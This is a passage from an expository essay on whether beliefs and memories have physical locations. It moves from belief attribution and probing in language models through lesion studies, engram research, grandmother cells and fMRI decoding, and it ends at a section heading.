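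Under this standard, a log entry can correctly attribute a belief to a system however the system stores it, even if the belief has no single location. Recording the mechanism responsible would be a further step, which Chalmers calls *mechanism logging*. A system also doesn't need a sophisticated mind to meet the standard. Chalmers extends it to "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the current temperature and has a target.

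Existing methods provide parts of such a log. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in 2024 on texts about a miniature world. They trained one probe to pick out names and another to pick out countries. A third determined which name the model had bound to which country, and together the probes yielded propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This comes close to what the 1990 argument ruled out. The method singles out one proposition without requiring it to have its own part of the network, because the representations of Greg and Italy can also be used in other propositions. However, the method works only for types of proposition chosen in advance. It also detects only what is active while the model processes a text, so it doesn't show where the model stores lasting knowledge.

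Other researchers changed a single stored fact in a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Like the fifth hidden unit in Network A, the edit affected some answers but not everything that would change if a person came to believe the same thing.

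Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards for crediting a language model with something like a belief. The internal state should be *accurate* where we'd expect the model to be right. It should be *coherent*, so that the model doesn't treat both a statement and its negation as true. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across subjects. The model should also *use* it to produce its output. Network A is accurate about its 16 propositions and bases its output on what it has stored, but nobody could test it for coherence in this sense, because its code can't express "not" or "if". None of the four standards requires each belief to have a separate part of the network.

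In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) address the more general question of when a system carries out a given computation over representations. They use *causal abstraction*, which compares a simple causal description with a system's detailed workings and checks that changes to one have matching effects in the other. For Clouseau, the simple description would have one variable for the hotel belief and another for the train belief. Researchers would have found the hotel belief if they could change whatever corresponds to its variable, without changing what corresponds to the train variable, and get the conclusions that the description predicts.

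Such a test still requires that beliefs can act separately, as we ordinarily assume, but not that they are in separate places. The network with two memories passes for both memories. A language model that reasons from one fact to another could also pass or fail, and unlike Network A, it would give researchers a real inference to test.

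## Locating functions and memories by damage

Nineteenth-century physicians relied on injury and disease to locate functions in the brain, because nobody could then change one memory and watch for a matching change in behaviour. When damage to part of a brain impaired an ability, they inferred that the ability was located in that part.

Showing that a person needs part of the brain for a function doesn't show that the part performs it. Cutting a radio's power cord stops the music, but the cord doesn't produce the music. Brain damage can likewise cut fibres that only pass through an area, or temporarily disrupt healthy tissue elsewhere, as in the zebra finches that soon sang again. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a part has no role because damaging it changes nothing, since another part may have taken over, as in the array of three disks.

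### From Gall to Hughlings Jackson

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, such as verbal memory and destructiveness, and assigned each to its own area of the brain. He judged the size of each area from the shape of the skull above it, which is a poor guide to the brain underneath. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains. He reported that their abilities declined and recovered together, and concluded that the cerebral hemispheres work as a single organ. In 1861 Paul Broca performed an autopsy on a patient who had lost almost all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe, which turned opinion back towards localisation.

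The English neurologist Hughlings Jackson, in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), accepted that damage to one half of the brain, nearly always the left, can leave a person speechless. But he warned that locating the damage that destroys speech and locating speech "are two different things". His speechless patients still understood him when he said "Gold is yellow", and one who could not form a sentence might still swear when annoyed. Some capacity for words had evidently survived, and Jackson placed it in the undamaged right half. He thought both halves handled words automatically, but only the left could also combine them deliberately.

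Jackson seems to have run a risk here much like the one he warned about. His patients still had part of the left hemisphere, and their understanding may have depended on it. In the same year, Carl Wernicke linked poor understanding of speech to damage further back on the left side. When an ability survives damage, we learn that the person could do without the lost tissue, but not which remaining tissue is responsible.

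### Lashley's mazes

The American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz added training to these experiments in 1902. He taught cats to escape from a puzzle box and then removed parts of their cortex, the outer layer of the brain. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a chapter from a history of psychology, only the cats with frontal damage forgot how to escape. Some of them relearned it quickly, so other tissue must have been able to support the skill.

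Franz taught his surgical methods to Karl Lashley, who used them on a much larger scale. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Lashley reported on rats that ran mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. He removed different amounts of cortex from different places and counted the rats' errors. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley later collected the correlations between the size of the damage and the loss of performance in these and similar experiments. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance worsened exactly in step with the amount removed, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the amount made no difference.

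| Task | Area damaged | Learning the task after the damage | Remembering it from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with 8 blind alleys | All parts of the cortex | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Maze with 3 blind alleys | All parts of the cortex | 0.65 | – |
| Maze with 1 blind alley | All parts of the cortex | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telling light from darkness | Visual area | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Lashley drew two principles from his results. *Mass action* means that performance of a complex task declines in proportion to the amount of tissue lost. *Equipotentiality* means that any intact part of an area can take over the functions of damaged parts. Lashley's equipotentiality is weaker than the property van Gelder later gave the same name, because a part that can take over a function need not already hold everything the damaged part held.

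The decline was probably steeper than "in proportion" suggests. Lashley and Wiley report that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reanalysed the data for the hardest maze and found that the rate of learning varied with the sixth power of the amount of intact cortex. If the rate is proportional to that power, a rat with 90% of its cortex learns at 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the normal speed, and a rat with 80% learns at 26%. There were hints of a threshold in other experiments, with a sharp drop once the damage passed 15% to 20%. Lashley and Wiley thought there were too few rats to decide between a smooth curve and a threshold.

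Lashley never thought the whole brain was uniform. Of the 22 correlations in the collection, 13 were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three were in between. One of the low correlations was for pattern vision, which depended on a critical area and not on how much tissue was missing. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarises his 1950 review as concluding that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex.

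The last row of the table covers rats that learned to tell light from darkness. Those that had learned before the operation lost more of the habit the more visual cortex they lost. Those that learned afterwards did about as well as normal rats. So an intact rat that has learned the habit seems to need its visual cortex to keep it, although a rat can learn the same habit without that tissue. Where the habit is may therefore depend on whether the rat learned it before or after the damage.

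The evidence for equipotentiality was weaker than the evidence for mass action. Lashley had compared groups of rats with damage in different places and found that they made roughly equal numbers of errors. But Lashley and Wiley conceded that the groups deviated from equality by 13% on average, which might have been a real difference. They also conceded that the damaged areas overlapped a good deal, which would tend to make the groups look alike.

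Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, repeated the test of memory for the hardest maze with 22 rats. Rats made more errors after losing 5% to 10% of the cortex from the parietal region, towards the back of the brain, or after damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Removing a similar amount from the frontal pole, at the very front, did not increase errors, and neither did a sham operation. The memory losses were small compared with those of Lashley's rats that were missing more than 15% of the cortex. So the amount removed may still matter a great deal, but the location of small lesions matters too.

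### One maze, several senses

W. W. Norton's chapter describes an objection that would undermine Lashley's conclusion even if the errors had been exactly equal. A rat can find its way through a maze by touch, smell, hearing and sight, and it may store what it learns from each sense in a different place.

Suppose a rat uses five kinds of cue and keeps what it has learned about each in a separate fifth of its cortex. It loses the use of one kind of cue for each fifth removed. Its errors will rise with the amount of tissue removed and will hardly depend on where the tissue came from, as Lashley found, even though every memory has its own place. A rat in a maze with one blind alley can probably manage with a single kind of cue, which would explain why the size of the damage mattered less there.

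Lashley tested this explanation in 1943. He trained blind rats in a maze and then removed their visual cortex. They lost the habit, so the visual cortex must contribute something besides visual cues. This doesn't restore the case for equipotentiality, since the visual cortex's contribution may differ from that of other areas.

The chapter also mentions the redundancy hypothesis, which says that the cortex stores copies of each memory in several places and adds more as the memory becomes better established. If so, the first losses should do little harm, because a complete copy remains. If each place instead stores a different cue, even the first loss should remove one, and a maze that offers only that cue should reveal the deficit.

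### Double dissociation

A patient who can do one task but not another may have lost a part that only the second task needs, or the second task may just be harder. Normal rats found Lashley's hardest maze 6.5 times as difficult as the easiest, but for rats with cortical damage the ratio was 20.6. Damage to one general ability could produce this difference, even if nothing used only for difficult mazes was damaged.

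Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient fails task A but manages task B, and another does the reverse. Broca's and Wernicke's patients are the classic example. Broca's patients could say very little but understood much more, while Wernicke's spoke fluently but understood poorly. If both tasks drew on a single ability and A needed more of it, damage could not destroy B and spare A. So a double dissociation is good evidence that the two tasks do not depend on exactly the same thing.

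If one injury abolishes the first of two tasks and spares the second, and another injury does the opposite, these results don't imply that each task has a separate module, although many researchers have inferred this. Suppose two areas both help with reading and with naming objects. The first supplies 70% of what reading needs and 30% of what naming needs, and the second supplies the rest. Suppose also that a person fails a task after losing more than half of what it needs. Losing the first area then abolishes reading and spares naming, and losing the second does the opposite, although each area serves both tasks.

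Some people with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones, and a few show the reverse. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both patterns by damaging a trained network that pronounced printed words by way of their meanings. The network had no separate components for the two kinds of word. Damage to the connections leading from letters to meanings impaired the reading of abstract words more. Severe damage to a "clean-up" loop, which pulls a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one, impaired the reading of concrete words more. Concrete words had many more features of meaning in this network, so the loop could correct them better, and losing it affected them more.

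In a sense the damage did locate something, because the two sets of connections do different jobs. But a researcher would be wrong to call those jobs "abstract words" and "concrete words". Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they removed. This is a problem for theories based on one or two unusual patients.

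### A processor that plays three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers know completely. It was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. In a simulation accurate down to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they removed one at a time and checked whether the console could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

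| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 |

Some of the 385 transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers could pair a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs with one that only *Space Invaders* needs and have a textbook double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor" grossly misleading. The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as adding two bits, and any program can use them. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Space Invaders* in its program, which the console reads from a cartridge and which the experiment left unchanged.

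The 1,565 harmless removals are just as easy to misread. Starting three games uses only some of a processor's functions, and a different game might well need some of the transistors that these three did not.

How much this tells us about brains depends on how closely the damage and the task resemble those in brain studies. Losing a single nerve cell rarely matters to a mammal, and studies of patients involve far larger areas. Jonas and Kording grant that removing something as big as the console's whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, though they would not call the result understanding. They also think the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation throughout. Their test therefore counts mainly against lesion studies that use tasks as complex as a video game. But most of what people and animals do is that complex, and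 it is very hard to devise a behaviour that draws on only one brain function.

### Tagging a memory

Lashley was looking for the *engram*, the lasting physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. Researchers can now mark nerve cells that were active while a mouse was learning and switch them on or off later. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, distinguish three kinds of evidence that such cells hold a memory. Correlation shows that the cells are active when the animal learns and when it remembers. Blockade shows that silencing them impairs the memory, and it uses the same reasoning as a lesion study but targets selected cells. Mimicry shows that activating them artificially produces the same behaviour as the memory would.

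Mimicry came last. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2% to 4% of the main cells are active in any one environment. They altered mice so that strongly active cells there would make a protein that causes a cell to fire under blue light, unless a drug in the mice's food blocked the process. The researchers withdrew the drug for two days, gave the mice electric shocks in one chamber, and restored the drug, so the cells active during that window became sensitive to light. Then they put the mice in a different chamber, where the mice had no reason to be afraid, and switched on the light.

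The mice froze, a sign of fear, about 15% of the time, compared with about 60% for mice returned to a chamber where they had been shocked. Withdrawing the drug for only one day, which tagged fewer irrelevant cells, raised the figure to 25%. Stimulating both sides of the brain in the original procedure raised it from 15% to 35%.

Light did not cause freezing in mice that had never received shocks, or in mice whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. In the most informative control, mice had cells tagged in a harmless chamber and later received shocks somewhere else. These mice had a fear memory, and light activated similar cells, but they did not freeze. The effect therefore depended on where the mice had been when the tagged cells were active.

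A further experiment by Ramirez and colleagues comes closer to showing what the cells stand for. The researchers tagged cells that were active while mice were in a harmless chamber, and later activated those cells while shocking the mice in a different chamber. Afterwards the mice froze in the harmless chamber, although they had never been shocked there. This is evidence that the brain used the artificial activity as a representation of that chamber.

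Even so, Liu and colleagues did not claim to have found the whole memory. They thought the tagged cells held a record of the place, which becomes a fear memory only when the amygdala, a region important for emotion, links it to the shock. They also pointed out that cells sufficient for recall may not be necessary for it, because another part of the hippocampus might reach the amygdala without them. Silencing experiments have since provided some evidence that such cells are necessary. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review, lists one in which turning off tagged cells in the dentate gyrus weakened the mice's fear but did not abolish it.

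### One fear memory in many regions

*Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* (2023) points out that most experiments of this kind have looked at a single region. A study that looks only in the hippocampus can't show whether the memory is also somewhere else.

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, counted active cells in 247 regions of the mouse brain. Some mice had stayed in their home cage, some had just learned to fear a chamber, and some were remembering it a day later. For regions in which both learning and recall activated significantly more cells than staying at home, the researchers calculated an "engram index":

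index = log₁₀ ( |learning − home| / |learning − recall| )

Each term is an average number of active cells. If a region has 100 active cells at home, 300 during learning and 280 during recall, the index is log₁₀(200/20) = 1. With only 200 during recall, the index is log₁₀(200/100), or about 0.3. A high index therefore means learning activates many extra cells and recall activates nearly as many.

The index covered 117 regions, but it compares numbers of cells and doesn't show whether they are the same cells. So Roy and colleagues also tagged the cells active during learning and looked for them again during recall. In 88 regions, more of the tagged cells were active than expected by chance. The two lists matched for about 60% of the regions.

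They then used light to activate tagged cells in 12 regions. Mice froze when the light activated cells in either of two regions where earlier work had found traces, or in any of seven where nobody had shown a trace of this kind of memory, including parts of the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. Activating randomly chosen cells in the seven new regions did not cause freezing. Nor did activating tagged cells in the remaining three regions. Two of these, which handle vision and touch, had met neither criterion, and the third had a low index and no reliable reactivation. The measures thus predicted the results well, but the researchers had picked the new regions partly because they did well on both measures, so the results may not hold for all 117 regions.

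A region can also fail this kind of test for technical reasons. Stimulating tagged cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, caused freezing when the light flashed four times a second but not 20 times a second. Researchers who tested only the faster rate would have wrongly ruled out CA1.

### Traces that change

The brain can retain a memory that an animal fails to recall. Mice forget most of what they learn in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that learned to fear a chamber when they were 17 days old and had forgotten it as adults. When researchers shone light on the cells tagged in infancy, the adult mice froze. A researcher who relied on behaviour alone would have concluded that there was no memory left to locate.

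More recent work suggests that the content of a memory can change as well. Ko and colleagues (2025) studied how memories of a particular place become vaguer, so that a mouse comes to fear similar places too. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* explains that the birth of new nerve cells in the adult hippocampus reorganises the circuits that hold the memory. Preventing the birth of new cells kept memories precise, and promoting it made them vague sooner. The review also reports that new cells gradually make traces in the dentate gyrus less specific. Cells tagged on the day of learning may therefore still be part of a memory weeks later, but help the mouse recall something different from what it first learned.

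### Starting a memory and holding it

If activating any of nine groups of cells can make a mouse freeze, the experiment can't show that one of them is *the* location of the memory. Each group may hold its own copy, or each may hold a part and be able to activate the rest, much as a Hopfield network recovers a whole pattern when a few of its units start in the right state. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (2013) suggests something like the second possibility for the dentate gyrus, where stimulating cells with light may cause freezing by activating cells in the amygdala that store the link between the place and the shock.

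Roy and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. Activating tagged cells in CA1 also increased activity in the amygdala and several other regions, and the overall pattern resembled that of natural recall. They then used a drug to activate several groups at once. Mice froze more with two groups active than with one, and more again with three, reaching about the natural level. A fourth group added nothing. If each group held a full copy of the memory, there would be no obvious reason for this increase. But the increase could also mean that each group sends extra excitation to the same few cells downstream, in which case the groups would be routes to the memory and not parts of it.

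Freezing is also a crude measure of what a mouse remembers. A mouse could freeze because it recalls the chamber, because it feels afraid without recalling anything in particular, or because the light has activated cells that help produce freezing. Roy and colleagues think the tagged cells in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region known to drive freezing, probably play this last role. They also mention a proposal that the hippocampus contributes the setting of a memory and the amygdala its emotional value. On that view, a single "fear memory" has several different contents, which could be in different parts of the brain.

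Reactivating a small group therefore shows that its cells can start recall in a brain where everything else is intact. To test whether the group holds the memory by itself, researchers would have to activate it while silencing the tagged cells in the other regions. If the mouse no longer froze, the group must have been working through the others. If it still froze, the researchers would need a test that only a mouse remembering that particular chamber could pass.

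## Locating contents from neurons and brain scans

Unlike a mouse that freezes, a person can say whom they recognise in a photograph. Recordings from human patients, and from animals doing more demanding tasks, therefore give researchers a better chance of working out what particular brain activity stands for. But these recordings mostly show what an observer can decode, and researchers need further evidence to show what the brain needs or uses.

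### A cell for one's grandmother

In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students a story about a surgeon who cut out the several thousand nerve cells that represented a patient's mother and erased the concept of her. The surgeon then turned to the cells that represented grandmothers. Neuroscientists have used the term *grandmother cell* ever since for a cell that represents one particular person or thing.

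Horace Barlow made a more cautious proposal in 1972. Early in the visual system, many cells respond at once to simple features such as edges. Barlow argued that relatively few cells are active at higher levels, and that each conveys much more. He compared these cells to a college of cardinals, in contrast to a single "pontifical" cell that combines all the information. A handful of cardinal cells would represent what someone is looking at, and each would mean something by itself.

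The best-known evidence comes from eight people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where their seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used the electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala. They showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects. They then showed several new views of each person or thing that had made at least one cell respond.

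Of 993 cells and small clusters of cells, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of these responded to different views of the same thing. One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume, and her written name. No shared visual feature could explain this response, so the cell seems to respond to her identity.

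In one patient, a cluster of cells in the hippocampus responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The activity matched what the patient took the building to be, as we would expect of a representation that can be wrong. Another possible explanation is that the two buildings simply look alike.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless denied having found cells that each stand for one thing. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The Aniston cell responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. The sessions were also too short to test more than a tiny fraction of what a patient could recognise, so if each cell had only one preferred subject, the researchers should hardly ever have found it.

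These cells also don't appear to be where recognition happens. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive images normally. An observer can tell from a few cells there that a patient is looking at Jennifer Aniston, but the patient probably doesn't need those cells to recognize her. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested that the cells help turn what a person sees into lasting memories. Rey, Gori and colleagues similarly argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that a full memory involves both these cells, whose responses mostly don't depend on how something looks or sounds, and cells in the neocortex that represent those details.

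### How many cells for how many things

The last of the three reasons can be made precise. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, defined a cell's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make the cell respond. The chance that it responds to at least one of S unrelated pictures is then

1 − (1 − a)ˢ

A true grandmother cell responds to only one of the things a person knows. If the person knows 10,000 things, the cell responds to 0.01% of them and has a less than 1% chance of responding to at least one of 88 pictures. Sessions with 42 cells, the average in these experiments, would then find a responsive cell about one time in three, but the actual average was 7.9 responsive cells per session. Redundancy doesn't explain the difference, because a thousand copies of the Aniston cell would leave fewer cells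 for everyone else.

Waydo and colleagues used such counts to calculate a probability for each possible value of a. The most likely value was 0.23%, and the mean was 0.54%. The table shows what both values imply for an average session, and for a medial temporal lobe with a billion cells in a person who can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things.

| Sparseness | Responsive cells per session | Pictures that activate some cell | Cells active for each item | Items for each cell |
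|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 7.7 | 8.1 | 2.3 million | 23–69 |
| 0.54% | 15.9 | 17.9 | 5.4 million | 54–162 |
| Recorded average | 7.9 | 16.4 | – | – |

Plaut and McClelland repeat an often-quoted summary that about two million cells respond to each item and each cell responds to 50 to 150 items. Those figures come from different rows of a table. If two million cells are active for each item, each cell responds to a few dozen items.

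Neither row fits the recordings completely. The lower value predicts the right number of responsive cells but only half as many effective pictures as were found. The higher value predicts the right number of effective pictures but the wrong number of responsive cells. The calculation assumes that all cells are equally selective, which they probably aren't, and some of the pictures may have shown related things.

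Other assumptions could shift the estimate either way. The true sparseness may be lower, because electrodes miss silent cells and the researchers chose pictures that their patients knew well. It may be higher if some of the unresponsive cells play no part in recognising objects. Leaving out half of them raises the mean from 0.54% to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues also consider that the cells may signal how recently or how often someone has seen a thing. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the system tracks, though millions of cells would still respond to each thing.

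Suppose Lettvin's surgeon removes all 5.4 million cells that respond to a patient's grandmother, at a sparseness of 0.54%. If the cells for different items overlap only by chance, every other item loses just 0.54% of its cells, which would hardly matter in a network that degrades gracefully. The operation would erase the representation of the grandmother and almost nothing else, although every cell removed had also helped to represent dozens of other things. A sparse distributed code can therefore give an item something close to its own location. Related items would suffer more, since they seem to share more cells, so removing the cells for Jennifer Aniston might well damage the representation of Lisa Kudrow.

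### Responding to a thing and coding for it

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In his view, a cell that *responds* to several things may still *code* for only one of them. When the 1981 model of word reading receives *blur*, for example, its unit for *blue* also becomes partly active, but that unit still stands only for *blue*.

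Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had never defined "coding for", and suggested that he must be talking about where a system's knowledge is rather than about the system's activity. Knowledge that is stored locally can still produce distributed activity. In the reading model, for example, *blur* activates several word units, although the model stores each word only in the connections of its own unit.

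This distinction weakens Bowers's evidence, because recordings of selective cells measure activity. They don't show that the knowledge needed to recognise Halle Berry lies in the connections of the cells that fire for her.

A selective response is limited evidence even about a cell's activity. Plaut and McClelland discuss a study of monkeys in which one cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The cell might have been responding to a feature that was distinctive among those 27 faces but common in general. If the other cells stood for faces the monkeys were not shown, as a defender of grandmother cells would say, the selective cell might also have responded to some of those faces. To prove that a cell responds to only one thing, researchers would have to test it on everything. If someone knows 10,000 things and a cell responds to 100 of them, we would expect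 that cell to respond to about one picture in 100.

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the estimate might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if every cell stood for a single thing and responded to 0.2% of all things, there could be only 500 things to recognise.

They extended their objection about the piece of toast to the tulips in a vase on McClelland's dining table, arguing that he could hardly have a cell for each tulip.

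Bowers answers in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory concerns only familiar things, so McClelland needs a cell for one particular tulip only if he can recognise that tulip among others. Otherwise a single cell for tulips in general is enough, and he identifies a tulip when that cell's activity passes a threshold. Page's definition also allows this answer.

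Bowers makes the same complaint about later experiments. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that cells in monkeys' face areas each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and that the pattern across about 200 cells identified a face. They took this to rule out cells for individual faces. But the monkeys didn't know the people whose faces they saw, so Bowers's theory doesn't predict dedicated cells for them. Bowers, Martin and Gale make this argument at greater length in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

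The reply answers the tulip objection and the charge that the brain would need billions of face cells, but it leaves the theory hard to test. Researchers would have to know which things a person treats as the same, and show that a cell responds more strongly to one of them than to anything else the person knows. Removing cells wouldn't easily settle the matter, because the surgeon's operation would have a similar effect on a sparse distributed code.

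A defender of local representation could also propose that every piece of toast a person has seen has its own unit, and that these units together identify the next piece. Plaut and McClelland think this concedes the argument, because the knowledge that identifies the new piece would be spread over the connections of many units, none of which is dedicated to that piece.

### Why a network might learn selective units

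Bowers also gives a reason for brains to have selective cells. Someone repeating a list of words must keep several in mind at once. If each word is a pattern over the same units, the patterns can blend ambiguously, as red and green did in the semi-distributed code. Researchers call this the *superposition catastrophe*. Units that each stand for one word or letter avoid it, because an observer can see which of them are on.

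In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a network to hold several words at once using the same units. The network learned units that responded selectively to individual letters and words, although its training did not specify how to represent them. It learned more of these selective units when it had to hold more words at once.

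A network with a unit for each word might be unable to handle new words. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, tested this using a network with 200 hidden units and 1,000 possible three-sound words. They trained it to recall lists of up to nine words, drawn from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. Both versions learned to recall familiar words, but only the one trained on 300 could recall new ones. It had learned local codes, which the researchers confirmed by removing hidden units one at a time.

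The result counts against the common assumption that networks generalise only through distributed representations, but it doesn't show that holding several items always requires local ones. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier network by Matthew Botvinick and Plaut recalled lists of familiar letters using a distributed code. Their own network also received each sound on a separate input unit, which may have made selective units easier to learn. And a unit that stands for a sound is very different from a cell that stands for somebody's grandmother.

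### Separate cells for a picture and a question

*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) studies how the brain represents a thing together with its circumstances. It reports recordings from 3,109 cells in the medial temporal lobes of 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", followed by two pictures for the patient to compare.

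The researchers had chosen pictures known to activate cells, and 597 cells responded differently to different pictures. Two hundred responded differently depending on the question, and only 73 did both. One cell fired for a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired during every picture if the question had been "Older?". Just 50 cells responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was which image was brighter.

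Hardly any cells therefore respond specifically to the combination of a biscuit and the question of its size. The patient's brain mostly represents the combination with one group of cells for the biscuit and another for the question, much as the semi-local code represented colour and shape separately. A decoder trained to identify the question using some pictures also worked with other pictures, as we'd expect from such a code.

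What a cell stands for can also depend on the task. Donoghue (2023) compared how the same human cells responded in a memory task and a navigation task. A significant number responded to stimuli in both. But some cells responded to stimuli in the memory task and to an item's position in a sequence in the navigation task. A label such as "Jennifer Aniston cell" may therefore describe only what a cell does in one experiment.

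### The face area and the patterns around it

Electrodes record from few cells and are implanted only in patients who need them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, but it measures changes in blood oxygen. Each *voxel*, the smallest volume it distinguishes, typically contains hundreds of thousands of cells.

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used fMRI to look for a part of the brain specialised for faces. They scanned 15 people and found that in 12 of them an area of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to common objects. They named it the *fusiform face area* and tested other explanations for its response in smaller groups. The area also responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces than to hands, even when the volunteers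 did the same matching task on both. So the area wasn't just responding to any complex image, to any body part or to closer attention.

This method locates a content by finding where the average response to it is highest. James Haxby and colleagues questioned that approach in 2001. A voxel that responds most to faces still responds somewhat to shoes and bottles, and those weaker responses might also carry information. If shoes produce responses of 3 and 1 in two voxels and bottles produce 1 and 3, the average is 2 for both. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that this tissue doesn't distinguish shoes from bottles, even though the pattern of responses across the two voxels does.

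Haxby and colleagues scanned six people looking at eight categories of images: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They divided each person's data into two halves and compared the patterns between halves. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half resembled the other half's pattern for shoes more than its pattern for bottles. The comparisons were correct 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

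Haxby and colleagues then removed the voxels that had responded most strongly to either of the categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94%. An observer could therefore tell that someone was looking at a face without using the tissue that responds most to faces. They concluded that representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap.

The accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because each comparison involved only two categories. To pick the right category out of eight, a decoder must get seven of these comparisons right. If they were independent, it would succeed about 75% of the time (0.96⁷), which is still far above the 12.5% expected by chance.

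Kanwisher's and Haxby's findings are compatible, since hers concern where the response to faces is strongest and his concern where information about faces is available. They disagreed about what the face area contributes to seeing other things. In 2002 Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher found that activity in the face area alone was a poor basis for telling non-face categories apart. This suggests that the area is specialised for faces, even if information about faces extends well beyond it.

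### Information that the brain may not use

Haxby's result shows that an observer with a scanner can read a category from activity outside the area that responds most strongly to it. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argue that many researchers go further and assume that if a decoder can read something from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie and colleagues call this assumption the *decoder's dictum* and reject it, because the decoder may use information that the rest of the brain does not use.

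In the primary visual cortex, cells that prefer lines of different tilts lie so close together that every voxel in a brain scan contains cells of every preference. Yet in 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong could decode from voxels which tilt a person was looking at. One explanation was that each voxel happened to contain slightly more cells that preferred one tilt. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues found that the decoder depended instead on a coarse map, in which responses varied with the tilt of the line relative to the centre of gaze. Other researchers have disputed how general this finding is. The decoder's success alone couldn't distinguish between the two explanations or show that later brain areas get information about tilt from the coarse map.

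Cells in the brain receive impulses from particular other cells, not a voxel's signal, so even a simple weighted sum of voxels may combine activity that no part of the brain combines.

One remedy is to check whether the decoded information is related to behaviour. Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Kanwisher did this in 2007 with a difficult task in which people categorised shapes. They could decode the category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in recognising objects. The pattern in the later area was clearer when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes, while the pattern in the early areas was equally clear either way. People need the early areas to see the shapes at all, but the category pattern decoded there made no apparent difference to their answers.

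Ritchie and colleagues recommend a related test. A linear decoder draws a boundary between two categories in activation space. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should be quicker to categorise objects whose activation patterns lie far from it, and experiments have found this for animate objects. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but it is still correlational, because a clear image could produce both a distinct pattern and a quick answer without the pattern causing the answer.

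### Stimulating and damaging face areas

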